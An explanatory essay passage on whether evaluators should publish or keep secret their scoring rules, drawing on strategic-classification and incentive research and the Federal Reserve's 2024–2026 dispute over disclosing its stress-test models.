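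Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study the general problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction *performative* if it influences what it predicts. A rule is *performatively stable* if it best fits the data it produces (0.68 in the scholarship example), and *performatively optimal* if no other rule would do better, with each rule judged after people have responded to it (0.59).

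"Performative Prediction" proves that retraining converges to a single stable rule if the population responds weakly enough to changes in the rule, relative to how sharply the evaluator's loss curves around its minimum. If the response is stronger, retraining can fail to converge. Under related conditions, the stable and optimal rules are close together, and the gap between them shrinks as the response weakens. These results are somewhat reassuring for an organisation that retrains on a routine schedule, provided its subjects cannot change their data much.

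Their framework also covers cases where a forecast changes the outcome without any gaming. A bank that thinks a borrower is risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In a simplified example, Perdomo and colleagues consider a coin whose bias shifts towards the forecast. If the best slope without feedback is 0.2 and the feedback strength is 0.1, their formulas give a stable slope of 0.22 and an optimal slope of 0.25. The optimal rule is stronger than the stable one, the opposite of the scholarship case, because a bolder forecast makes the coin more predictable.

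This generality makes the approach less useful to an evaluator who needs to know why subjects responded, or what they would do under a hidden rule. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that performative prediction relies on assumptions about how smoothly the data shift, whereas other models start from what people want.

### Rules that allow for gaming, or invite it

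The scholarship foundation should use a lower weight because the effort needed to game the measure rises smoothly and differs between applicants. Under other assumptions about effort, the best published rule can be quite different.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models accept-or-reject decisions as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant, who has seen it, may spend money or effort to change the data before Jury applies it. Jury wants to classify people according to their original data. The paper's opening example is a school that has noticed that pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school selects on that basis, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

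Suppose the school wants the children from homes with more than 50 books, and a place is worth the price of 20 books to any family. The school can publish a pass mark of 70 books. A family with 55 books buys 15 more, while a family with 45 would need 25 and buys none, so the school admits exactly the children it wanted. Lovén and Tarkoma's raised bar works the same way. Hardt and colleagues prove that a threshold of this kind is the best possible rule whenever the cost of a change is the cost of the new position minus the cost of the old one, or zero if that is negative. They also give an efficient method for finding the threshold from examples.

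For the school to sort families accurately, every family with 51 to 69 books has to buy books it doesn't want. The accuracy depends on books costing every family the same. If some parents can borrow a hundred books for the day of the inspection, no pass mark will sort the families correctly.

An evaluator should sometimes encourage gaming. Gamba and Hennessy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, study a lender that sets interest rates with a formula based on a figure the borrower can inflate. In one version, inflating always adds the same amount, say one point, but costs some borrowers more than others. If the formula's slope is moderate, only some borrowers inflate the figure, and the lender cannot tell an honest 4 from an inflated 3. If the slope is steep enough, everyone inflates it, so every reported 4 is a true 3 and the lender can correct for the inflation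 by lowering the constant in its formula.

Gamba and Hennessy find that if the true figure predicts repayment strongly enough, the lender should post a steeper slope than the clean data support. If it predicts repayment only weakly, the lender should post a shallower slope, as Frankel and Kartik would advise. When borrowers' costs rise smoothly, as the scholarship applicants' do, the refitted and committed models are numerically similar, and the lender gains little by committing.

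In all of these models, an evaluator should consider how subjects will respond when choosing a rule to publish. A weak rule is best in only some of them, and an evaluator can't tell whether to use one without knowing how much effort different responses would take.

### Finding the rule in practice

Hennessy and Goodhart offer a procedure for when the costs of manipulation are known. For each set of weights it is considering, the evaluator works out how people would alter their figures in response, applies those changes to its clean data, and judges the weights on the altered data. In the scholarship example, this means judging each weight w by (1 − w)² + w⁴ rather than by (1 − w)², which the clean data alone would suggest.

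Hennessy and Goodhart also connect the problem to *ridge regression*, which statisticians normally use to stop a model from fitting noise. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, and gaming biases predictions in proportion to the same sum if the cost of manipulation rises with the square of its size. Similarly, gaming in the scholarship model raises the average award by w² times average gaming ability, which is 2 points at a weight of 1 and 0.7 at 0.59. The standard penalties are the wrong ones, though, if the cost depends on the percentage by which people change a figure. Frankel and Kartik note that most of Hennessy and Goodhart's analysis concerns manipulation that loses no information once the evaluator accounts for it, so it deals mainly with the bias that the foundation removed by adjusting its constant.

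In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the costs. Hardt and colleagues tested how much errors in these estimates matter, using 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian site called Apontador, half of them spam. They assigned rough costs to changing 15 features. For example, a spammer can easily add words to a message but loses business by removing the web link. They gave their algorithm an inaccurate version of these costs, while simulated spammers responded according to the accurate version. Their classifier did better than a standard one even when the spammers gamed only a little. This suggests that approximate costs may be good enough, but the simulated spammers behaved as the model assumed, and real ones might not.

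The best rule is also hard to compute when there are many features and the costs have no convenient structure. Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to it is then NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to rules that are only locally best, meaning that no small adjustment would improve them. An evaluator with a complicated criterion may therefore have to publish a rule that is good enough rather than the best one.

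### When effort also raises quality

So far, the marks that applicants added reflected no real learning. Suppose instead that half of each added mark does, so that m extra marks raise quality by m/2. The error becomes (1 − w)² + w²(w − ½)². The clean-data weight of 1 now has an error of 0.25 instead of 1, and the best published weight rises from 0.59 to about 0.78, with an error of about 0.10. If the added marks reflected learning in full, a weight of 1 would have no error.

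The foundation may also value the learning for its own sake. At a weight of 0.78, the average applicant's quality rises by 0.78. If the rule were secret and applicants believed the weight was zero, the foundation would measure everyone perfectly, but nobody would learn anything extra. Frankel and Kartik point out that an evaluator who values the effort should put more weight on the score than accuracy alone would justify, possibly more than the refitted rule does.

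They reach a similar conclusion for an evaluator who wants to measure gaming ability itself. A college, for example, might reasonably think that someone good at preparing for one test will be good at preparing for later ones. With the variances used here, the best committed weight exceeds the refitted one once gaming ability makes up more than about 38 per cent of what the college wants to predict.

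## The case for keeping the criterion secret

In the scholarship model, hiding the weight helped the foundation only when applicants guessed it too low. People who favour secret criteria usually make a stronger claim, that a subject who doesn't know what counts will put some effort into everything that might, and that the evaluator would prefer this to effort concentrated on a few published features. Jeremy Bentham made this argument about civil service examinations in his *Constitutional Code* (1830), reasoning that candidates who could not tell which part of the syllabus the examiners would pick would have to learn all of it.

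The scholarship model could not have shown this effect, because its applicants had only one way to raise their scores and did not mind risk.

### Why uncertainty can spread effort

In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018), Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer work out when the argument for secrecy holds. They model an employee who has two tasks and knows which is easier for him. The employer wants both done but doesn't know which one the employee finds easier. The example below follows their reasoning with made-up numbers.

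A health ministry pays a hospital manager a bonus for shorter waiting times and fewer infections. She finds progress on infections 10 per cent harder than progress on waiting times, while other managers find the reverse. If she makes *a* units of progress on waiting times and *b* units on infections, the burden of her effort is ½(a + 1.1b)².

Suppose the ministry announces a bonus of 0.5 for each unit of progress on either task. The tasks differ in difficulty by only 10 per cent, but because the bonus is the same for both, she works only on the easier one, waiting times, and ignores infections. She stops at a = 0.5, beyond which the effort of another unit would outweigh the bonus.

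If the ministry knew which task a manager found harder, it could pay her 10 per cent more for that task, and she would be willing to work on both. Since it doesn't know, it might offer managers a choice of two contracts, one paying more for reducing infections and the other for reducing waiting times. But each manager would be tempted by the contract that pays more for the task she already finds easy. Ederer, Holden and Meyer show that no menu of announced contracts with fixed rates per unit can get both kinds of manager to balance their efforts.

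Now suppose the ministry says that it will pay 1 per unit on one of the tasks, chosen by a coin toss, and will reveal the result only at the end of the year. The average bonus per unit is still 0.5, so a manager who doesn't mind risk behaves as before. A manager who dislikes risk notices that she will get no bonus at all if the coin picks infections, and she insures herself by working on them too. With the usual formula for risk aversion, the difference between her two efforts is

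a − b = ln(1.1)/r,

where r measures how much she dislikes risk. When r is 1, she makes 0.28 units of progress on waiting times and 0.18 on infections. Her total falls from 0.50 to 0.46, but the ministry now gets some work on both tasks. When r is 4, the two figures are 0.24 and 0.22.

This costs the ministry money, because the manager now faces a gamble and will want a higher basic salary to accept it. Her bonus also depends on one measure instead of two, so errors in the measures no longer partly cancel out.

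Ederer, Holden and Meyer find that an opaque scheme is more likely to beat the best announced one under four conditions:

- The employer needs both tasks done, so that extra work on one is a poor substitute for work on the other.
- The employee has only a weak preference between the tasks. If infections were 50 per cent harder in the example and r were 1, the manager would go back to working only on waiting times.
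- The employee dislikes risk a good deal, since that is the only reason to spread the effort.
- The measurement errors are small or closely correlated. Averaging two measures would then remove little noise, so the employee loses little when only one of them counts.

In another version of the model, the employer picks the cheaper formula after seeing the results. The employee's weaker task is then likely to be the one that counts, which gives the employee another reason not to neglect it.

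These results support only a narrow kind of secrecy, in which the manager knows both formulas and the odds but not how the coin will fall. If the ministry told her nothing, she would act on her own guess about what counted, and she might guess waiting times.

### What the Federal Reserve's stress test computes

The fullest recent argument about secrecy concerns the annual test of large banks run by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Fed tests whether each bank has enough capital to survive a severe recession and still lend. Capital is roughly the money that shareholders have put in or left in, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors suffer any.

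The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors first writes a scenario, with paths for 28 variables such as unemployment and house prices. Its models then project each bank's losses and revenue in that scenario. From these it calculates how far the bank's main capital ratio would fall, meaning its common equity as a percentage of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Since 2020 the result has helped to set a legal requirement called the *stress capital buffer*. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) gives the formula:

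buffer = starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends.

Suppose a bank with a trillion dollars of risk-weighted assets starts with a capital ratio of 12 per cent, falls to 9 per cent in the stress scenario, and plans dividends worth 0.5 per cent. Its buffer is the 3-point fall plus the dividends, which comes to 3.5 per cent, or $35 billion, on top of the basic minimum. If the bank finds a way to raise its lowest projected ratio to 9.4 per cent, it needs $4 billion less capital, even if a real recession would hurt it just as badly. A bank whose buffer is already 2.5 per cent gains nothing by doing this, because the buffer cannot go any lower.

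Banks knew a good deal about the test before the recent changes. The Board announced the scenario by 15 February each year and published each bank's results in June. The Federal Reserve (2019) also adopted an "enhanced disclosure" of the models, which described some of their structure and listed the key variables. So banks knew the key variables and eventually the scenario, but not the exact weights. The timing also protected the test. The Board applied the scenario to balance sheets dated 31 December, so most of a bank's positions were already fixed when it learned the details.

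### From the lawsuit to the published equations

In December 2024, bank trade associations sued the Board. They objected that parts of the test were opaque and argued that the Board should seek public comment on its models and scenarios. The Board announced that month that it would do so. Michael Barr, a governor who had previously led the Board's supervision of banks, opposed the change. In his September 2025 speech, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025), he said the Board had made the announcement both in anticipation of the lawsuit and in response to it.

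In October 2025, a staff memo to the governors formally proposed that the Board publish the "equations, variables, and coefficients" of every model, along with assumptions, limitations and rejected alternatives (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability of the Board's stress testing framework*). The Board would also invite comment on the scenario every autumn, and on any material change to a model before using it. American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* reports that the governors approved the proposal by six votes to one, and that the Federal Reserve had earlier been wary of such openness. Barr cast the vote against.

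In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that it would keep existing buffers until 2027, so that new ones could rest on models that took public comments into account. It announced the final rules on 30 September (Federal Reserve, 2026), after the governors again voted 6–1, as Kyle Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports that the rules settle the models for the 2027 test and that the Board will average two years of results from 2028. The Board expects the changes to cut yearly swings in requirements by about half without materially changing the total.

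On 3 December 2026, bank trade groups told a federal court in Ohio that they were dropping their suit over the Federal Reserve's stress tests (Hill 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

### Barr's objections and the Board's replies

Barr compares full disclosure to handing out the test questions in advance. He argues that the details of a financial crisis aren't known beforehand, so the details of a resilience test shouldn't be either.

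Barr's main example of gaming is the "macro hedge", a short-term contract that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. Some banks bought these hedges in the late 2010s. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely, and they reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In practice they would have offered little protection, because a bank would have had to keep renewing them as the economy got worse, and the price would have become prohibitive. Barr adds that supervisors eventually dealt with the problem.

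The example shows that banks will game the test when they can, but they did this while the equations were still secret. A bank could buy a macro hedge knowing only that the scenario would be a deep recession, as it always is by design. Withholding the coefficients didn't prevent this, and supervisors ended it by looking at what the banks had bought.

Publishing the coefficients also makes it easier for a bank to compare its own loss estimate for each kind of loan with the one from the Board's model, and then buy the loans whose losses the model underestimates. Barr (2025) predicts in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that banks will do this. He says the proposal contains an admission that gaming will increase but no attempt to estimate how much capital will be lost.

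The staff memo presents the same knowledge as a benefit, because a bank that understands how its risks affect its buffer can plan better and will get fewer surprises. Both predictions can be right. If the model sets the right buffer for a risky loan, a bank that drops the loan to reduce its buffer has become safer. If the model sets the buffer too low, a bank that responds to it becomes riskier. Which effect is larger depends on how often the models are badly wrong and whether the banks can tell.

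The proposal keeps part of the protection that timing gave. The Board expects to release each draft scenario around 15 October, but it also proposed moving the balance-sheet date from 31 December to 30 September, so a bank would still see the scenario only after that date. But the bank could guess more of the scenario beforehand, because the Board proposed detailed guides for seven more variables. Barr thinks these guides will make gaming easier and leave less room to probe unusual risks.

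#### A one-way ratchet

Barr also expects public comments to weaken the test. Banks have good reason to object where a model makes them hold too much capital, but no reason to point out where it lets them hold too little. If the Board acts on these comments, capital requirements will drift down even if every comment is correct.

The memo's answer is that academics and financial analysts can comment as well as banks. They have less at stake, though, and the first round, on the 2026 scenario, drew only five comments. The Federal Reserve described them as thoughtful and as covering a range of views. The final scenario was substantially similar to the draft, so that round shows no sign of a ratchet. One change in the final rules even seems to go the other way. Banks with large trading books will now face two hypothetical market shocks each year, and the one that causes the bigger loss will count.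 That should also make it less useful to hedge against just one of them.

Barr believes the weakening began before anyone had commented. Along with the disclosures, the Board proposed changes to its models of credit, market and operational risk. He calculates that these would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion. The staff expected no material change in total requirements, because a new revenue model would largely offset these changes. Barr doubts that the offset will last, since the new model would rely partly on banks' own estimates of income and expenses, which they would have a reason to make more optimistic.

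The $115 billion is a serious objection to the new models, but it doesn't measure the effect of publication, because the Board could have published the old models unchanged or weakened them in secret.

#### Models that stop adapting

Banks invent new products, and a model that leaves them out will miss more of the risk over time. Barr worries that the models will be updated too slowly if every important change first requires a full round of consultation. He cites Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant American mortgage companies, whose supervisory stress tests became formulaic before the 2008 crisis and missed the growing danger.

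Aiken and colleagues concede that disclosure could delay important changes while risks build up in areas the test treats lightly. Their proposal limits the delay by requiring consultation only for material changes, which they define as those that could move one bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average by at least 0.1. Regulators could probably add a new risk to the models without consultation while it was still small, but they would have to consult on a large and sudden one, where speed matters most.

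When the Board froze the buffers in February 2026, Barr (2026) said in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* that the stagnation he had predicted was already happening. Banks would go on holding capital against the risks they had carried in an earlier test. This is a drawback of consultation, though it may be limited to the first round.

#### Crowding into the same assets

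Like the scholarship foundation, a bank supervisor cares how accurately it judges each case, but it also has to care whether its mistakes about different banks happen together. Suppose its models underestimate losses on warehouse loans. If the models are secret, some banks will hold many of these loans and others few. Publishing the models would let every bank see that the loans require too little capital, and all of them may buy more. A fall in warehouse prices would then hit the whole system at once, and no bank would be able to help or buy out another.

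Barr also argues that publishing the official equations gives banks less reason to spend money on an independent view of their risks, which deprives supervisors of a source of second opinions. The memo concedes that disclosure could contribute to this "model monoculture". It offers no specific remedy, but weighs the danger against the expected benefits of public accountability, outside feedback, better planning and closer scrutiny by investors.

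#### What the banks do with uncertainty

The effect Bentham hoped for has a rough equivalent in banking. Banks could not predict their capital requirements exactly, so they held some extra capital as a *management buffer*. Barr expects them to reduce this buffer as the stress test becomes more predictable. Senator Elizabeth Warren made a similar complaint about a plan to steady the requirements from year to year. "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide," she said, according to Banking Dive.

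Banks see the same extra capital as a cost of the Board's secrecy, because they could have lent it or paid it out. Michelle Bowman, the Board's vice chair for supervision, objects on other grounds. In Reg Report's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment, citing need for transparency* (2025), she says that capital requirements should not be shielded from meaningful public scrutiny. Volkova, in *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*, quotes her complaint that banks had no meaningful way to appeal. Bowman argues that a regulator should not impose costly requirements through a rule that no outsider can check. That could be true even if secrecy made the test more accurate, but it does not rebut the prediction that banks will game the test.

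To address this, Barr would stop using the test to set requirements, put fixed buffers into ordinary regulations, and add new capital rules for banks with large trading operations. No bank's legal requirement would then depend on the test, so it could stay secret, and banks would have much less reason to game it. But he admits that the buffers would fit each bank's actual risks less closely. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, replied that his plan would abandon the Board's move towards transparency.

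One of Barr's arguments, which doesn't depend on any forecast about banks, is that disclosure is hard to reverse. A regulator can keep its models secret now and publish them later, but once it has published them, it cannot make them secret again until it has changed them substantially. Barr therefore thinks the Board should have asked for comments on whether to disclose the models before disclosing them.

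### What the first published test can show

As of December 2026, no test has set capital requirements using the published models, so nobody has measured how publication affects them. In the test the Board ran in June 2026, capital fell by less than in any test since 2020 (Kyle Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*).

This fits Barr's argument but is weak evidence for it. The Board had changed several models, and Barr had already described the proposed scenario as mild by past standards, so capital would probably have fallen less even if no bank had reacted. The buffers were also frozen, so banks had much less reason to game that test. The 2027 test will be more informative because requirements will depend on it, but analysts will still have to separate the effect of publication from the effects of the new models, the new scenario and the economy.

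### When a secret test discourages good lending

Even if secrecy makes every bank careful, the result may not be what the regulator wants. In Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams's model (*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, 2023), revealing the test leads to gaming, but hiding it can make banks avoid investments that would benefit society, for fear of failing it. The following example simplifies their argument and uses invented numbers.

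A bank is thinking of lending to small builders. The regulator's model assigns these loans a stress loss between 0 and 10, and the bank considers every value equally likely. The loans benefit society if the loss is 4 or less. The regulator passes the bank if the loss is 6 or less, because once the bank has made the loans, forcing it to raise capital over a moderate shortfall would do more harm than good. Gaming happens when the loss is between 4 and 6, because the bank passes even though the loans don't benefit society.

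Suppose the bank gains 3 if it lends and passes, and loses 6 if it lends and fails. If the model is secret and the bank has a 0.6 chance of passing, it expects 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 6 = −0.6 from lending, so it never lends, even when the loans would have been good. If the model is public, it lends whenever the loss is 6 or less, including the harmful cases where the loss is between 4 and 6.

The regulator can do better by revealing only whether the loss is above or below a cut-off of 4. If the loss is below 4, the bank knows that it will pass and makes the loans. If the loss is above 4, the bank has only a one-in-three chance of passing and does not make them. The bank therefore makes all the good loans and none of the bad ones.

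A bolder bank, which loses only 1 by failing, needs a different cut-off. Under secrecy its expected payoff is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.4, so it always lends. A cut-off of 4 doesn't stop it, because a one-in-three chance of passing is still good enough. The regulator has to raise the cut-off to about 4.7, so that the cases above it have only a one-in-four chance of passing. It then accepts a few bad loans just below the cut-off to prevent the rest.

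| What the regulator reveals | Cautious bank lends when | Bold bank lends when |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Never | Always |
| The exact loss | Loss is 6 or less | Loss is 6 or less |
| Whether the loss is below the best cut-off | Loss is 4 or less | Loss is about 4.7 or less |

Leitner and Williams prove that a cut-off is the best *monotone* rule, roughly one under which a better result in the model never gives the bank less encouragement. Without that restriction, the best rule can be more complicated.

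The regulator can also encourage lending without revealing anything by making the test easier. If it passes losses of up to 7, the cautious bank expects 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 6 = 0.3 and starts to lend. But the bank then lends whatever the loss turns out to be, and the regulator has to tolerate larger shortfalls. Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure may be the better choice even when the regulator can adjust the pass mark. This can happen when banks have a large appetite for risk, as the bold bank does, or when capital shortfalls do little damage, since gaming then does society less harm.

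Their paper therefore only partly supports each side in the Federal Reserve dispute. It backs Barr's claim that banks will exploit a model they can see. It also gives a reason to take seriously the Board's hope that banks will lend more once they know how much capital each line of business requires, although neither side has measured how much good lending the old secrecy prevented. Published equations reveal far more than a cut-off would, because a bank can use them to find every kind of loan that passes, including those that pass only because the model is wrong.

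To set a cut-off, a regulator would have to judge how much banks fear failing. If the regulator in the example mistook the bold bank for a cautious one and set the cut-off at 4, the bank would always lend, as it did under secrecy. The opposite mistake would do much less harm, because a cautious bank facing a cut-off of 4.7 would make only a few bad loans.

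## The case for publishing the criterion

Leitner and Williams's regulator could choose how much of its model to reveal and keep the rest secret. It also knew how each bank would behave when left to guess. Much of the case for publication comes from doubting that evaluators have this much control and knowledge.

Four arguments support publishing the criterion. The first comes from cryptography, where designers assume that an enemy will learn everything about a system except its key. The second is that subjects who misread a hidden rule make the evaluator's verdicts worse. The third is that a known rule can lead people to improve instead of gaming it. The fourth is that people have a claim to know the rule used to judge them. An evaluator can accept any one of these arguments and reject the others.

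### Ciphers and their keys

The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). The famous one is that the system should not need secrecy and should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. He meant secrecy about the tables, code books and machines needed to use the cipher. An army has to give these to many officers, so the enemy could capture a copy in any battle, even if nobody takes a bribe.

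In a cipher that moves every letter forward by some number of places, the method is the shifting and the key is the number. Kerckhoffs wanted a key that correspondents could remember without notes and change whenever they liked. Gantmann and Akhawe note in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people who cite him often forget the second requirement. He did not think changing keys could rescue a weak cipher, though, because an army on a long campaign could not count on being able to change them.

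Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, likewise assumed in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) that "the enemy knows the system being used". He called this assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, and realistic in the long run because one must expect the enemy to discover the system.

An evaluator can take this precaution by asking how its rule would perform if every subject knew it. The scholarship foundation did so when it judged each weight by the gaming it would cause. But the precaution is not in itself a reason to publish the rule. Kerckhoffs wanted a cipher that would stay secure if the enemy captured it, but he did not suggest disclosing it to them.

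The larger difficulty is that a scoring rule usually has no key. Shannon defines a secrecy system as a family of transformations, one for each key, and observes that a system with only one key "has no secrecy", because the enemy can decode a message just as the recipient does. Likewise, when a benefits agency publishes its points and cut-off, any household can work out its own score exactly as the agency will.

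The agency's weights would make a poor secret key, even if it published only the list of features. Shannon's definition of a key is broad enough to include them, because he counts uncertainty about the type of cipher as part of the key. But in many common ciphers one key is as good as another, so an army that suspects a leak can pick a new one at random and lose nothing. The agency gives a refrigerator 10 points because that is roughly what owning one reveals about a household's living standard. If it switched to 2 points to confuse people, it would also misjudge their living standards.

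Petitcolas (2023) argues in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* that every secret in a security system is a possible point of failure, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace. By that standard, Barr's point that the Federal Reserve cannot easily make its stress-test models secret again is a reason not to rely on their secrecy. But publishing the models would not necessarily make the test safer, because it would remove a weak protection and the regulator would still have to find a stronger one.

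Some checks do have a secret key. *Kerckhoffs-Compliant Watermarking for Physical Design IP Protection* (2026) describes a way to hide ownership marks in the layout of a computer chip. The methods for placing and verifying the marks are public, but a secret key picks which objects carry them. Without the key, someone who wants to erase the marks must either disturb a large share of the eligible objects or try to guess the marked ones from their physical features. The analogy with cryptography fits evaluations like this, where the evaluator can withhold something arbitrary and replaceable, much better than it fits a bare table of points.

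### What a hidden rule costs the evaluator

The school in Hardt and colleagues' example wanted children from homes with more than 50 books. Because any family would buy up to 20 books to get a place, the school published a pass mark of 70 and sorted the families perfectly. Now suppose the school keeps the same pass mark but doesn't publish it. Families would then guess the mark from which of their neighbours got in.

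| Families' guess | What a family with 60 books does | Deserving families the school refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 70 (correct) | Buys 10 and gets in | None |
| 69 | Buys 9 and fails | All those with 51 to 69 books |
| 65 | Buys 5 and fails | All those with 51 to 69 books |
| 75 | Buys 15 and gets in | Those with 51 to 55 books, who think a place costs too much |

A guess one book too low does as much damage as a guess five too low, because either way every family that buys books stops short of the cutoff. Guessing too high harms the school's accuracy less, although families with 70 to 74 books buy some they don't need.

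*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies evaluators who, like this school, use a rule designed to withstand gaming by people who know it, then hide the rule and hope that people's guesses will be close enough. The paper calls these evaluators optimistic. Each person being evaluated infers a rule from a sample of other people's features and verdicts, then changes their own features accordingly.

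Their *price of opacity* is

error when subjects respond to their guess − error when they respond to the true rule.

The rule is the same in both terms. In the scholarship model, the foundation could choose a different weight once it hid the rule, so the 0.21 found there measures something slightly different.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding such a rule can change verdicts in only one direction. Anyone whose verdict changes would have passed under the published rule and fails under the hidden one. If these people deserved to pass, the evaluator has made new mistakes, and if they didn't, it has corrected old ones. The price is certain to be positive if

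share of subjects whose verdict changes > 2 × error of the published rule.

Suppose the published rule misjudges 5 per cent of subjects and hiding it changes the verdict for 12 per cent. At most 5 of those 12 points can be corrections, because the published rule made only that many mistakes. At least 7 points are new mistakes, so the total error rises by at least 2 points. Hiding a rule always makes verdicts less accurate when it changes more than twice as many as the published rule got wrong, and it can also do so when it changes fewer.

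In a simulation with one feature and a population of which half deserved to pass, the price of opacity was about 0.5 when subjects had seen only a few examples, because nearly every deserving subject failed. It fell to about 0.3 once they had seen around a hundred examples, then stopped falling, even though their guesses were by then almost perfect. The school example suggests that this is because even a slightly low guess can make a deserving subject fail.

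The researchers then used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American website where people lend to each other. They let simulated applicants adjust six features, such as available credit and the amount requested. When applicants had few examples to learn from, hiding the rule lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points. The drop was still about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 other cases, far more than a real borrower is likely to see.

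These figures show what could happen but don't measure what a real lender loses. The applicants' reactions came from the model, and the "correct" answers were Prosper's own risk grades, not records of who repaid. The main experiments also assume that applicants aim exactly at the line they inferred. A cautious family that guessed 69 books would probably buy a few extra to be safe, and would get in.

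Hiding the rule can also reduce error. Ghalme and colleagues construct a population, a mixture of two overlapping groups, in which it does so however many examples the subjects see. This happens when the published rule lets through many people who should fail, and confusion about a hidden rule stops more of them than of the people who should pass. An evaluator therefore can't assume that publication will improve its accuracy without knowing something about the people near the cutoff.

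Knowing what subjects believe would also help. If the school knew that families always guessed five books too high, it could set a secret pass mark of 65. Families would aim for 70, and everyone with more than 50 books would get in as before. Ghalme and colleagues show that an evaluator that can predict people's responses to a hidden rule can learn a good rule in much the same way as one that publishes. An evaluator that hides its rule usually lacks that knowledge, and publishing is a simple way to get it.

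#### Hiding a rule that is still changing

Many evaluators revise their rules as they go. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies an evaluator that judges applicants one at a time and learns from its mistakes. If the evaluator hides its current rule, applicants respond to a weighted average of past rules, as students might use a university's earlier cut-off scores to prepare. Each step back in time multiplies a rule's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1, so older rules count for more when γ is close to 1.

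They compare the greatest number of mistakes the evaluator might make in each case. Hiding the rule multiplies this bound by up to roughly

k/(1 − γ),

leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor. Here *k* is the largest number of different true profiles that applicants could alter to look like one and the same profile. If *k* is 5 and γ is 0.9, the factor is 50.

The 1/(1 − γ) arises because applicants remember past rules. Suppose an evaluator replaces a bad rule it has used for a long time with the right one. If γ is 0.9, the first seven applicants after the change still give more weight to the old rule than to the new one. They prepare for the wrong thing, and the evaluator may misjudge them even though its rule is now correct.

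The *k* comes from applicants who change their profiles in vain. In the usual model of a public rule, an applicant who can see that no change within reach would help leaves the profile alone. If the evaluator later learns that it should have accepted this person, it can see the true profile and correct the rule. Under a hidden rule, five kinds of applicant may all change to the same useless profile, and the evaluator can't tell which kind it wrongly rejected. Shao and colleagues show that the same loss can occur under a public rule if applicants make pointless changes for reasons other than secrecy.

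A factor of 50 is a worst case. Shao and colleagues prove that each part of the factor is unavoidable in some settings, but not that both parts always apply together. They assume that the evaluator doesn't randomise and that the rules it is considering include a perfect one. An evaluator that already had that rule and never changed it would make no mistakes in their model, whether or not it published the rule, because past and present rules would be the same. The result is therefore most relevant to organisations that keep adjusting a secret formula, as many do to stay ahead of gaming.

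### Directing effort into improvement

In the cases so far, everything subjects did to raise their scores was waste. Publication looks better if the evaluator can choose a rule under which the best way to score well is to improve at what the score is meant to measure. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when such a rule exists.

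Their example is a student whose grade depends on a test and on homework. An hour of cheating adds 3 marks to the test, and an hour of copying answers from the internet adds 3 marks to the homework. An hour of studying adds only 2 marks to each. Suppose the student has ten hours and wants the highest possible grade.

| Weight on the test | Grade from studying | Grade from cheating on the test | Grade from copying homework |
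|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| 80% | 20 | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| 20% | 20 | 6 | 24 |

The student can raise the test mark fastest by cheating and the homework mark fastest by copying, but does neither when the two marks have equal weight. The same is true for any weight on the test between one-third and two-thirds. The student studies instead because studying improves both marks, while cheating and copying each improve only one.

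Whether suitable weights exist depends on how quickly the student can get the same marks without studying. Ten hours of study produce 20 marks on each piece of work. Getting those marks dishonestly would take 6 hours and 40 minutes of cheating and the same amount of copying, which is more than ten hours in total. But if cheating and copying each yielded 5 marks an hour, the student could match ten hours of study with four hours of each and use the remaining two hours to raise the marks further. In that case, no weights would make studying worthwhile, and neither would any more complex formula in which better marks lead to a better grade.

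Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this test works in general. If bad effort can replace good effort and save time, no reasonable rule will produce the good effort. Otherwise a simple weighted sum will, and they give an efficient method for finding the weights. The number of hours the student has and how fast the returns to effort diminish affect which weights are right, but not whether such weights exist.

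A teacher who has found good weights has a reason to announce them, because a student who wrongly believes that the test counts for 80 per cent will cheat even if the true figure is 50. A student who thinks the figure is equally likely to be 90 or 10 will study, because the expected grade depends on the average, but the teacher could have got the same result by announcing 50. Secrecy helped the ministry more in Ederer, Holden and Meyer's model because the hospital manager disliked risk and no single activity improved both of her results.

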